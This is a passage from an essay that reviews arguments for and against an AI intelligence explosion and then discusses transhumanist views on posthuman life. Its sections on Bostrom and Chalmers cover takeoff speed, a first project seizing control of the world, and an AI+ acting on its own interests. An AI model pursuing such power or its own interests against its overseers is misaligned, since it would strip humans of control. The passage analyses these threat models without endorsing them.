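The explosion occurs in the step from AI+ to AI++. Suppose a creator builds a system more intelligent than itself. If that system and each of its successors can improve on their own designs by at least the same proportion, the series eventually passes any given level of intelligence. Chalmers calls the assumption behind this the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

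If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. The thesis might fail if the gains shrink. In Chalmers's example, a 10 per cent gain is followed by gains of 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on, so the total improvement never exceeds about 21 per cent, which is too little to produce AI++.

The thesis only has to hold for one kind of system that people can build, over enough generations to reach superintelligence. Chalmers shows that the argument doesn't depend on intelligence being a single measurable thing, which many people doubt. It works for any capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, as long as the abilities we care about improve along with it. An explosion in programming ability would matter much less if it brought no improvement in science or strategy.

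Chalmers's direct evidence for the proportionality thesis is thin. He points out that a fairly small difference in ability separated Turing, who designed a computer, from an average person, who designs nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024) objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is one case from the very start of a field, when the easy ideas were still available. Chalmers thought that denying proportionality was perhaps the most promising way to resist his argument. When he replied to 26 commentaries on his paper two years later, he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on proportionality.

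### What could prevent it

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles by which part of the argument they would break.

| Kind of obstacle | What would go wrong |
|---|---|
| Structural | Intelligence has a ceiling near our level, or humans cannot build anything cleverer than themselves, or the gains shrink with each generation |
| Correlation | The capacity that amplifies itself does not bring other important abilities with it |
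| Situational defeater | A disaster such as a global war, or a shortage of energy or money, interrupts the work |
| Motivational defeater | People or AI systems do not want to build the next generation, or somebody prevents them |

Chalmers considers shrinking gains the most serious structural problem, but thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely to stop an explosion. Governments might ban the research, or an AI+ might decide that creating a cleverer successor was against its own interests. When he discussed a ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not try to impose one, since a foreign power might then develop the technology first.

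Chalmers accepts that a single AI+ strongly motivated to build better AI would be enough if it came first. If it arrives later, other AI+ systems may already be in a position to hold it back.

### Bostrom's formula

The three premises say little about speed. Bostrom deals with speed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a chapter called *The Kinetics of an Intelligence Explosion*. He separates the date at which a machine reaches human level from the time it then takes to go far beyond, which he calls the takeoff. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. His formula for the pace is

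rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. When it is high, a lot of effort produces little gain. Bostrom admits that the formula is only qualitative until someone says how to measure the two quantities. The formula is close to a definition, and his argument depends on his claims about those quantities.

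Recalcitrance usually rises as people use up the easy improvements, but it can also fall. A jigsaw puzzle is easy at first, when you can find the corners and edges, then gets harder, then becomes easy again when few pieces remain. Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low around human level. A project could buy more computers and run more copies of its system. The project might have been missing only one key insight. A machine with a ten-year-old's understanding and a computer's reading speed might master the Library of Congress within weeks.

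The library example is less convincing now. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's notes on the book, one participant asked why a machine that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level. Language models did learn that way, so engineers used much of the available text before the takeoff Bostrom had in mind. Bostrom himself recognised that buying more hardware might not be easy either, if the first human-level system already ran on very expensive supercomputers.

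Bostrom's case for rising optimisation power has held up better. At first, people do most of the work of improving the system, and they will probably put in more money and effort as it becomes more promising. Later the system may reach what he calls the crossover, where it contributes more to its own improvement than people do. From then on, any gain in its ability also increases the effort going into the next gain.

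Feedback becomes powerful when a product does nearly all the work of improving itself, but most useful tools are far from their crossover. The reading-group notes give the example of Google making its search engine 10 per cent faster. If Google's employees spend 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching, the improvement saves them 0.05 per cent of their time, and the next improvement comes only 1.0005 times as fast.

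In one of Bostrom's two scenarios for the period after the crossover, recalcitrance stays constant and the system applies all its intelligence *I* to improving itself. Then d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k*, where *k* is a constant, so intelligence grows exponentially, perhaps with a very short doubling time.

In the other scenario, constant outside effort *c* has been doubling the system's capability every 18 months, which implies that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*. Once the system's own effort is added, the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*. Starting from the crossover, where *I* = *c*, the next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18, and *I* reaches infinity 18 months after the crossover. Bostrom offers this as an illustration, not a forecast. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one, but does not rule out a slow one.

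### When progress accelerates

An explosion does not require recalcitrance to fall as steeply as 1/*I*. To find the minimum, let *C* be the total research done so far and *S* the capability of AI software, and suppose that

*S* = *C*^*r*.

The exponent *r* is the returns to research, the number of times capability doubles when cumulative research doubles. Doubling the research doubles capability if *r* = 1 and quadruples it if *r* = 2.

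Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, count software as having doubled when the same hardware can do the work of twice as many AI researchers. Research then proceeds at a rate proportional to *S*, and with suitable units

d*C*/d*t* = *S* = *C*^*r*.

If *r* = 1, this is exponential growth. Otherwise, starting from *C* = 1, the solution is

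*C* = [1 − (*r* − 1)*t*]^(−1/(*r* − 1)).

When *r* is above 1, growth is hyperbolic: the bracket shrinks to zero at *t* = 1/(*r* − 1), and both *C* and *S* go to infinity then. When *r* is below 1, the bracket grows with time, so *C* and *S* keep rising but remain finite.

The threshold also has a simple explanation. For *S* to double, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling of *S* takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. But the researchers doing it are now twice as productive. Each doubling time is therefore the previous one multiplied by

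2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

If *r* = 2, the next doubling takes 1.41 times as much research as the last, but the research goes twice as fast, so the doubling takes 0.71 times as long. If *r* = 0.7, the next doubling takes 2.69 times as much research and, even at twice the speed, 1.35 times as long. If *r* = 1, the extra research and the extra speed cancel out, and the next doubling takes the same time as the last.

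Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. With *r* = 2, the next three take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and the infinite series adds up to 12 ÷ (1 − 0.707), or about 41 months. The table gives the month in which capability reaches each level for several values of *r*.

| Capability (start = 1) | *r* = 2 | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 20 | 23 | 24 | 28 |
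| 16 | 31 | 41 | 48 | 79 |
| 1,024 | 39.7 | 75 | 120 | 642 (53 years) |
| 1,048,576 | 40.9 | 99 | 240 | about 1,100 years |
| infinity | 41 | 110 | never | never |

Crossing the threshold makes little difference at first. With *r* = 1.2, Davidson and Houlden's median guess, capability reaches sixteen times its starting level only seven months sooner than on the exponential path, so someone watching the first few doublings could easily mistake one path for the other. Progress can also be large with *r* below 1. At *r* = 0.7, capability still rises a thousandfold in about half a century, which might satisfy Chalmers's "within decades", although progress slows throughout.

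Without the feedback, a fixed number of human researchers would take 2^(1/*r*) times as long for each doubling as for the last, so progress would slow down for every value of *r*. Bostrom's 1/*I* scenario is more optimistic than this model, because in it constant human effort doubles capability at regular intervals, which no finite *r* can produce.

The same generous assumption underlies what Chalmers calls the speed explosion, an argument that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. If designers double computer speed every two years, and they run on those computers themselves, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and the whole series takes four years.

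### What the simple model leaves out

The model assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done, but people working in parallel duplicate some work, and extra researchers are less useful without extra computers for their experiments. Davidson and Houlden account for both effects with a parameter *p*, which changes the multiplier to 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)). The table above uses *p* = 1, while their median assumptions imply *p* = 0.3. At *r* = 2, each doubling then takes 0.90 times as long as the last, and a series that starts with a 12-month doubling ends after about ten years instead of 41 months. The threshold stays at *r* = 1, but progress above it accelerates much more slowly.

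Even this version assumes that researchers can make up for scarce computing power to a fair extent. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers the case where researchers and computing power are strong complements, so that more of one is little use without more of the other. The process then dies out however many automated researchers there are, because they end up waiting for experiments to finish. Finding out whether this is the case, and what *r* is, requires measurement, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* criticizes the work so far for using "flawed data and models".

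### Why the process stops short of infinity

In the *r* = 2 example, the twentieth doubling takes about twelve hours and the fortieth takes less than a minute. Nobody could train and test a new AI system in that time. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that training each new generation could take months. Better algorithms also make training quicker, so training time need not stop the acceleration early on, but it would make the last part of the curve impossible.

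Hardware also limits how good software can get. Every computation takes time and energy, and a given set of chips can do only so many per second. Davidson and Houlden remark that no program will ever make a basic calculator perform as well as a top human expert. As software gets closer to the best possible for its hardware, less is left to improve, and *r* must fall. More hardware would raise the limit, but only as fast as someone can build it, and the laws of physics limit that hardware too.

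Davidson and Houlden represent this by subtracting a fixed amount from *r* at every doubling, so that *r* reaches zero at the ceiling. If the ceiling in the *r* = 2 example is twenty doublings up, at about a million times the starting level, capability reaches 1,024 in month 44 instead of month 40. By then *r* has fallen to 1 and doublings are at their fastest, taking a little over five weeks each. They then lengthen, and the eighteenth takes about nineteen months. Capability therefore follows an S-curve, like those Kurzweil describes for single technologies.

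The possible size of an intelligence explosion therefore depends on how far human intelligence is below the limits set by physics. Chalmers thinks it unlikely that we are near those limits, and it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop just short of them.

### How this differs from Kurzweil's singularity

The argument does not give a date for the explosion. The 41 months in the example begin when AI takes over the research, and the model leaves that date open. Bostrom points out that someone might expect a very long wait followed by a very quick takeoff. Good predicted a date and was wrong, but his mechanism does not depend on it. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote that their institute did not know exactly when the explosion would come. They suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that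 would take new insight, which is a reason to doubt dates based on trends in hardware prices, such as Kurzweil's.

The explosion also produces successors to human beings, whereas Kurzweil expects humans to merge with machines. Bostrom thinks that linking brains to computers will be very difficult at first. Even if it worked, he argues, most of the combined system's intelligence would eventually be in the computer. Chalmers likewise expects brain enhancement to be at best an early stage, because biological tissue is slow and the brain's architecture may limit what anyone can add to it. People might still keep up by leaving biology behind, for example by uploading their minds, but the feedback loop does not require them to take part.

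The people who make this argument worry much more than Kurzweil does, because if machines improve themselves without us, the result depends on the machines' goals. Bostrom writes that in a fast takeoff, people might notice nothing unusual before "the game is already lost", so only precautions already taken would help. He also argues that the first project to take off that quickly would probably finish before any rival started, which might give it enough power to control the world. A slow takeoff would leave time for governments to respond and competitors to catch up.

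Chalmers looks for safety in the values of the early systems, since each generation may pass its values on to the next. An AI based on a human brain would probably start with roughly human values, including faults we already understand. An AI designed from scratch might not, and its designers would have to choose its values deliberately. He is not confident that they would do this, because commercial and military competition might push them to ignore any constraint that slowed them down.

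## The case against a discontinuity

Many critics of the singularity accept that machines may surpass people, but doubt that the improvement will keep accelerating. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, makes a careful version of this case. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that AI may approach the human level, and disputes only the assumptions about growth. He rejects the hypothesis that the intelligence of self-improving systems will grow at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and decide what happens to us.

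The growth has to last, because many quantities rise very fast for a while and then level off. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model predicted that it would reach infinity in 2026. The United Nations projection that Thorstad cites shows it levelling off at about 11 billion.

### How much proof the claim needs

Thorstad starts from the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low prior probability, so showing that explosive growth is physically possible would not be enough. In Bostrom's illustrative model, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 18 months, and a forecast of growth like that needs more support than analogies.

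AI researchers find explosive growth more plausible than Thorstad does. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a survey in which the median researcher gave it a 20 per cent chance of occurring within two years of high-level machine intelligence. These are only opinions, and the claim Thorstad disputes is stronger, since it also requires the growth to continue across many orders of magnitude. But good evidence, even if it is not extraordinary, is enough to support a claim that starts with a 20 per cent probability.

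Defenders have also replied with a weaker claim. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a 2025 paper by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of Forethought, separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argues that the weak version is much easier to support and nearly as worrying for AI safety. Thorstad answered this kind of reply in an October 2025 Into AI Safety interview, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*. He called the weak hypothesis "an entirely different claim" and said that until recently everybody had agreed that a singularity meant accelerating growth.

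Not every account of the singularity requires a rising growth rate. Thorstad's own paper notes that Chalmers used exponential growth, which has a constant growth rate. The AI researcher Toby Walsh also defines the singularity by exponential growth in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, a sceptical paper presented in 2016 and published in 2017. A weak version can still involve a discontinuity. If AI progress became ten times faster and then stayed at that pace, it would break from the previous trend without sustained acceleration. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* argues that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still change what AI can do quickly enough to matter for safety.

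### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research yielded more than forty drugs approved by US regulators, but by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Rich countries spent over 60 per cent more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

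The main evidence comes from "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They treat growth as the product of the number of researchers and the productivity of each. To count researchers, they divide research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so that higher salaries are not counted as more research. They then divide the growth rate of some output by this count to get research productivity. A growing economy spreads its researchers over more products, so a fall in the overall figure might mean only that each product gets less attention. They therefore also examined individual cases, including chips, crops and medical treatments.

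Moore's law is their clearest case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but Thorstad reports that by the end the industry needed eighteen times as much research effort to sustain that pace. For the economy as a whole, *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) cites the finding that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

These figures weaken the case for an intelligence explosion less than they appear to. An explosion requires returns to research, *r*, above 1, which means that capability more than doubles when cumulative research doubles. If research effort has grown at a steady rate, cumulative research grows at the same rate, so the same data give a rough value of *r*. The economy-wide row of the table assumes productivity grows by about 1.7 per cent a year.

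| Output | Time for output to double | Time for research effort to double | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 2 years | about 10 years | about 5 |
| Productivity of the US economy | about 40 years | 13 years | about 0.3 |

So the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find has an *r* far above the threshold. Suppose that AI software gave the same returns and did its own research. Each doubling would take 15 per cent more research than the last, but twice as much research capacity would be available. After ten doublings, the next one would take four times as much research as the first, with about a thousand times the capacity to do it. Transistors do not do research, so the chip figure shows only that falling research productivity is compatible with an explosion. The economy-wide figure, if it applied to AI software, would rule one out.

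Thorstad replies that diminishing returns come from the problems themselves, so AI researchers will face them just as people do. He also argues that even a small decline becomes large when it compounds over many rounds. Both points are true, but research capacity compounds too. A commenter on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that Thorstad forgot this in a blog post, though not in the paper. We therefore need to know how large *r* is for AI, and estimates for chips or drugs can't settle that.

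### Bottlenecks and physical limits

The slowest necessary part of a process limits how fast the whole can go. If nine-tenths of the steps in an algorithm become instantaneous and the rest don't change, the algorithm runs only ten times faster. Thorstad applies this to self-improvement. Better software may depend on new chips, which depend on mines, factories and power stations, and nobody can make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight.

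He sometimes says that one bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. A bottleneck would limit the speed of research, which would end the acceleration but could leave progress ten times faster than before. The limit also rises as AI handles more of the work, from tenfold at 90 per cent to a hundredfold at 99 per cent and a thousandfold at 99.9 per cent. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), research capacity eventually grows at the same rate as effective computing power, or at the rate at which this limit rises as the share of human-only tasks shrinks, whichever is lower. If some important share of the work always needed people, the second rate would fall to zero.

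Time may be the hardest bottleneck. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, defines the generation time as the time one round of the feedback loop takes. If each round takes at least a month, at most 24 rounds fit into two years. However much each round adds, capability will still be finite, though it may be enormous. It can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Growth can also be faster than any exponential without ever reaching infinity. Kurzweil's double exponential is one example, and Ord obtains such growth when capability *A* rises at the rate *A* log *A*. Many simple models exclude this possibility because they use only powers of *A*. Ord's result favours the sceptics on a mathematical singularity, but it leaves room for very fast progress.

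Computing power for experiments may become a bottleneck sooner than either. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes this as one of the strongest objections to an explosion driven by software alone, a possibility Forethought's researchers take seriously.

The physical constraints Thorstad cites are mostly about chips. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat if engineers push too much energy through them, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. These facts count heavily against Kurzweil's predicted date, which depends on hardware getting cheaper ever faster. They count much less against an explosion in software, which by definition uses existing chips. To prevent a discontinuity, physical limits would have to stop progress close to the human level, and Thorstad's argument doesn't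 show that they would.

### Capability that lags behind its inputs

Thorstad's remaining reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. Few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved linearly.

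Whether that is slow depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so 400 more points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. A program that gains the same number of points every year therefore improves its odds exponentially. Walsh raises a "quibble" against believers in the singularity, that exponential growth looks linear if we measure intelligence on a logarithmic scale. The same problem affects Thorstad's argument. He invites his opponents to supply a better measure on which performance grows exponentially, but neither side has a scale that everyone accepts.

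The intelligence explosion should be judged by a narrower measure, how much research an AI system gets done. In the discussion of *Rebooting the Singularity*, one critic objects that exponentially more computing brings only linear gains in a chatbot's accuracy, and that identical copies bring no new ideas. Kirk-Giannini replies that the copies would work on different tasks in parallel instead of retrying the same one. He imagines duplicating Ava, a talented engineer. Her copies could retrain and specialise, whereas a company that hires more people has to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The critic grants that a few Avas would be useful but expects a company full of them to share every blind spot. Both could be right, depending on how many copies there are.

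Thorstad's sharpest criticism of Bostrom also depends on the scale used. Bostrom assumed, partly because of Moore's law, that constant human effort doubles a system's capability every 18 months. Thorstad shows that this misreads the history, since the effort behind Moore's law rose eighteenfold. He concludes that recalcitrance, the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence, has been rising. But the eighteenfold rise is in effort per *doubling*. A chip gained about three million times as many transistors per year in 2014 as in 1971 for eighteen times the effort, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000. Thorstad's conclusion follows only if intelligence grows far more slowly than the number of transistors.

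Thorstad's objections to the rest of Bostrom's case are more persuasive. Faster brain emulations, bigger libraries to learn from and more hardware are all plausible improvements, but Bostrom gives no reason to think they would continue long enough to produce superintelligence. As Thorstad says, the suggestion that a single insight might be enough does little more than restate the original hope.

He also objects to Chalmers's example of Turing. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still unable to design a computer, so greater intelligence may not bring a greater ability to design intelligent systems. It is also not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, as the next step of an intelligence explosion would require. That was a fair point about early computers, but today's AI systems write much of the code used to build their successors.

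### Walsh's six arguments

Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but doubted that it would improve itself exponentially. He thought people might have to program much of it "painfully" themselves. Two of his six arguments, diminishing returns and limits to intelligence, overlap with Thorstad's. His argument about diminishing returns also included Allen's complexity brake, the idea that understanding gets harder as it deepens.

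Two more of Walsh's objections concern what could start an intelligence explosion. He uses Vinge's example of a dog that thinks faster but still won't play chess to argue that speed alone does not bring intelligence. This is a good reply to anyone who relies on Moore's law alone, but it does not apply to speeding up a system that can already do research. He also objects to treating human intelligence as a special tipping point, since it is one part of a spectrum that runs from cockroaches upwards. The models avoid this objection by setting the threshold at the point where AI can do AI research without people. Walsh accepts that such a threshold may exist but doubts that we are clever enough to build a machine that reaches it.

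Walsh's "meta-intelligence" argument, which he considers one of the strongest, is that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at learning tasks. He wrote that deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but no speech recogniser had improved deep learning, and all the better algorithms had come from human effort. People also find it much easier to learn a skill than to learn how to learn. The distinction still matters, but his observation that only people had improved the algorithms is out of date. Ord lists cases in which AI has found better methods for training neural networks, sped up matrix multiplication, written code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them.

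The sixth argument is about computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. If a problem with *n* variables takes 2^*n* steps, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more variables in the same time. Other problems are undecidable, which means no algorithm solves every case. Walsh concludes that even an AI that improves exponentially will encounter problems it cannot solve well.

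In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the field's main assumptions about how hard problems are. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (2026) that many results that used the hypothesis to show other problems to be hard have now lost their support.

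Faster computers help much more when the running time grows less than exponentially. For example, if a method took 2^√*n* steps and one machine could handle 10,000 variables, a machine a thousand times faster could handle about 2,100 more in the same time, instead of ten more. But P versus NP remains open, so nobody knows whether 3-SAT has a method whose running time grows only as a fixed power of *n*. The refutation also leaves undecidable problems undecidable, and it does not affect problems that have been proved, without assuming the hypothesis, to need exponential time.

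Walsh's general claim therefore survives, but with fewer convincing examples. It already had a weakness as an argument against an explosion. It works only if improving AI requires exact solutions to the hardest cases of such problems, and engineers have made great progress with approximate methods. Walsh accepts that these methods often work in practice but thinks their quality has limits too. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replied to all six arguments. He agreed that a singularity might not happen but thought it more likely than Walsh did.

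### AI as normal technology

Even if AI research advanced explosively, the rest of the world might still change gradually. This is the central idea of "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of useful applications, and both from diffusion, in which people and organisations come to rely on those applications. New methods can appear within months, but diffusion can take decades, because companies have to reorganise their work, retrain their staff and satisfy regulators.

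Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. Productivity rose substantially only when they rebuilt factories around production lines, about forty years after the first power stations. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against measuring adoption by the number of users. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

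*AI as Normal Technology* also predicts a transformation as large as those brought by earlier general-purpose technologies, spread over decades, with people still in control. A follow-up guide in September 2025 explains that "normal" does not mean trivial or predictable. Two months later, a joint statement set out common ground with *AI 2027*, a scenario of runaway AI research. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can, and that AI of that strength, if developed and deployed in the near future, would not be normal.

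AI tools also spread most easily within AI research, because the companies that invent the methods employ the people who use them and can adopt a new tool the same week. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would not prevent an intelligence explosion, though it would delay much of its effect. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that rapid transformation of society would require the whole economy to improve itself, including the physical work that still runs at human speed.

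### Quiggin's knife-edge

The economist John Quiggin had worked out an economic version of this problem two decades earlier. He sketched it on a group blog in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005) and developed it in *Singularity draft review (crossposted at CT)* (2005), a review of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. He republished the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, after noticing that it anticipated the current debate about AI and growth.

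Quiggin argued that people who work with computers mistake progress in computing for progress in general. He cited his copy of Kurzweil's book, which the American publisher had sent by sea. It took six weeks to arrive, about as long as a steamship would have taken in his great-grandfather's time. Outside computing, he thought, change had become very slow, and the average American spent more time in the car than a generation earlier.

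He then asks what happens if computing power keeps doubling every two years. Computers might do mostly the same things as before at almost no cost, in which case their contribution to economic growth would shrink towards zero. Or digital technology might take over one activity after another, and each would begin to improve at the pace of computing. That had already happened in communications, where technical progress jumped around 1990 from 4 or 5 per cent a year to 70 per cent.

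The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If the price halves and people buy three times as much, they spend 50 per cent more in total, and computing's share of the economy rises. If they buy only 1.5 times as much, they spend 25 per cent less, and its share falls. The share stays constant only when the elasticity is exactly 1. Quiggin calls this a knife-edge, because the familiar growth of about 3 per cent a year continues only if the elasticity stays very close to 1.

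His argument thus shows how rapid progress in computing could either speed up the rest of the economy or fail to do so. In 2005 he guessed that the elasticity was slightly above 1. The subtitle he added in 2026 says that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away, which is hard to reconcile with a month in which AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. But the economic argument does not depend on that date, and it never led him to dismiss explosive growth. Five years of 70 per cent annual growth would multiply an economy fourteenfold, and he thought even a small chance of anything like that was worth planning for.

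## The transhumanist case for exceeding human limits

Transhumanists believe it could be very good to stay healthy for centuries or to have thoughts that no present brain can hold, a question we can't settle using growth rates. They also believe that people should be free to find out. These claims are separate, since someone might think a posthuman life would be very good and still want to ban the technology, or think it worthless and still let others choose it.

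In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More uses "trans-humanism" to stress the debt to the Enlightenment, with its trust in reason, science and human effort. He uses "transhuman-ism" to stress the departure from earlier humanists, who relied on education and culture to improve people, whereas transhumanists would also alter the body and brain. For More, human nature is one point on an evolutionary path, and we owe it no allegiance. In *A Letter to Mother Nature* (1999), he thanks nature for our complex brains and long lives, then announces amendments to human nature.

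More says transhumanists want continual improvement, not a perfect, finished state. He also denies that they hate their bodies or are terrified of death. He argues that being dead is not a bad condition, because it is no condition at all, but that dying ends our ability to experience, create and explore.

*The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) sets out the movement's common ground. The board of Humanity+ adopted the current text in 2009. Its eight points include the hope of overcoming ageing, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering and our confinement to Earth. The declaration favours wide personal choice over enhancement and advocates the well-being of all sentient beings, including animals and any future artificial minds. In "Transhumanist Values", Bostrom's central claim is that as many people as possible should have the chance to become posthuman,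 which he says requires technological progress, global security and wide access.

### Why a posthuman life could be good

*Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) gives the most careful argument for the claim about value. It defines a posthuman as a being that has at least one of three general capacities, healthspan, cognition or emotion, to a degree far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. Healthspan is the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive. Cognition covers memory, reasoning and attention, and the appreciation of things like music and humour. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and respond fittingly to events and other people. Someone who stayed fit for 300 years would be posthuman, even with an ordinary mind.

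Bostrom argues that some posthuman ways of being would be very good, and that it could be good for most people alive today to become posthuman in one of those ways. He sets aside whether anyone can become posthuman, what it would cost and how it would affect society. So even if he is right, it doesn't follow that anyone should build the technology.

Bostrom begins his case for extending healthspan with what people already do to protect their lives. They install airbags, go to the doctor and demand higher pay for dangerous work. One review of such evidence put the value of a statistical life at about $7 million for American workers in their prime, meaning that a worker wants roughly $700 to accept an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death. People's stated preferences are less consistent. In one survey, only 27 per cent wanted to live to 100 or beyond, but 64 per cent said that reaching 100 would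 be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking, alcohol or stress. Bostrom suspects that people answer questions like the first with culturally approved attitudes. The second question may also have made them picture a healthier old age.

Bostrom gives more weight to the views of people who are already old. A study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98 asked how much of their remaining life they would give up for excellent health. About 41 per cent would give up none, and another 28 per cent would give up at most one month in twelve. Bostrom compares younger people who doubt the value of great age with able-bodied people who say they would rather die than be paraplegic, although most paraplegic people find their lives worth living. The patients' answers are good evidence that another healthy year is worth having at any age people now reach, but much weaker evidence about life at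 170, an age Bostrom imagines a posthuman reaching in perfect health.

Bostrom's argument about cognition has a similar form. A hundred dollars means far less to a millionaire than to a poor person, but musically gifted people seem at least as eager as anyone to become more musical. If gains in ability are still rewarding at the top of the human range, it would be odd for them to become worthless just above it. Bostrom admits he relies on anecdote and personal observation. He also acknowledges that some people may have become gifted because they wanted the ability more from the start, in which case their eagerness is weak evidence of its value.

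Emotion is the hardest case, because people disagree about what would count as an improvement. Bostrom points out that young children cannot understand why adults care so much about romantic love. Adults may be equally unable to understand feelings that human brains are not built to have. This comparison is a reason to keep an open mind, but it is not evidence that such feelings are possible.

Bostrom also makes a more general argument, in which he imagines a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and the sea, and suggests that such a large area probably contains something of great value. Bostrom argues that the range of lives open to posthumans is likewise far larger than ours, so there is little reason to suppose that ours already includes all the best ones. But a larger range probably includes worse lives too, and he accepts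 that some posthuman lives would be horrible. His thesis needs only a few good ones, but anyone thinking of becoming posthuman would also want to know how to find them.

### Whether it would be good for us

Joe Bloggs might agree that the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than his own. He would still gain nothing if someone turned him into Haydn, because he would lose his memories, goals and personality and so cease to exist. Bostrom's second thesis holds only if becoming posthuman differs from this kind of replacement.

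He thinks it can be, because enhancement can add capacities without taking any away. His case is strongest when the change is gradual, the person freely chooses each step, and old memories, abilities, relationships and basic desires survive. Longer healthspan poses the least difficulty. If doctors were going to stop your ageing overnight, you might worry that the treatment would fail and kill you, but not that you would cease to exist if it succeeded.

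The bioethicist Walter Glannon objects that the memories and intentions that make someone a single person could not last 200 years or more. Bostrom replies that he can easily think of projects that would take him centuries, and that better memory would keep people connected to their past. By Glannon's reasoning, it would also be undesirable for small children to grow up, since they make no plans for adulthood and adults forget what being small was like.

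Bostrom's main analogy for becoming posthuman is growing up. If we define identity loosely, an infant survives the change into an adult, and a human could survive a comparable change into a posthuman. The infant does not survive under a strict definition, but nobody considers growing up a misfortune. Either way, he argues, identity gives us no reason to remain human, and if people normally matured into posthumans, we would pity anyone who failed to.

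The analogy answers the worry about identity well, but it is less helpful as a guide to action. Adults can guide children because they know where childhood leads, whereas nobody has yet become posthuman. The remark about pity also weakens Bostrom's case, because if misfortune means missing the normal development of one's kind, people who remain human have not suffered one.

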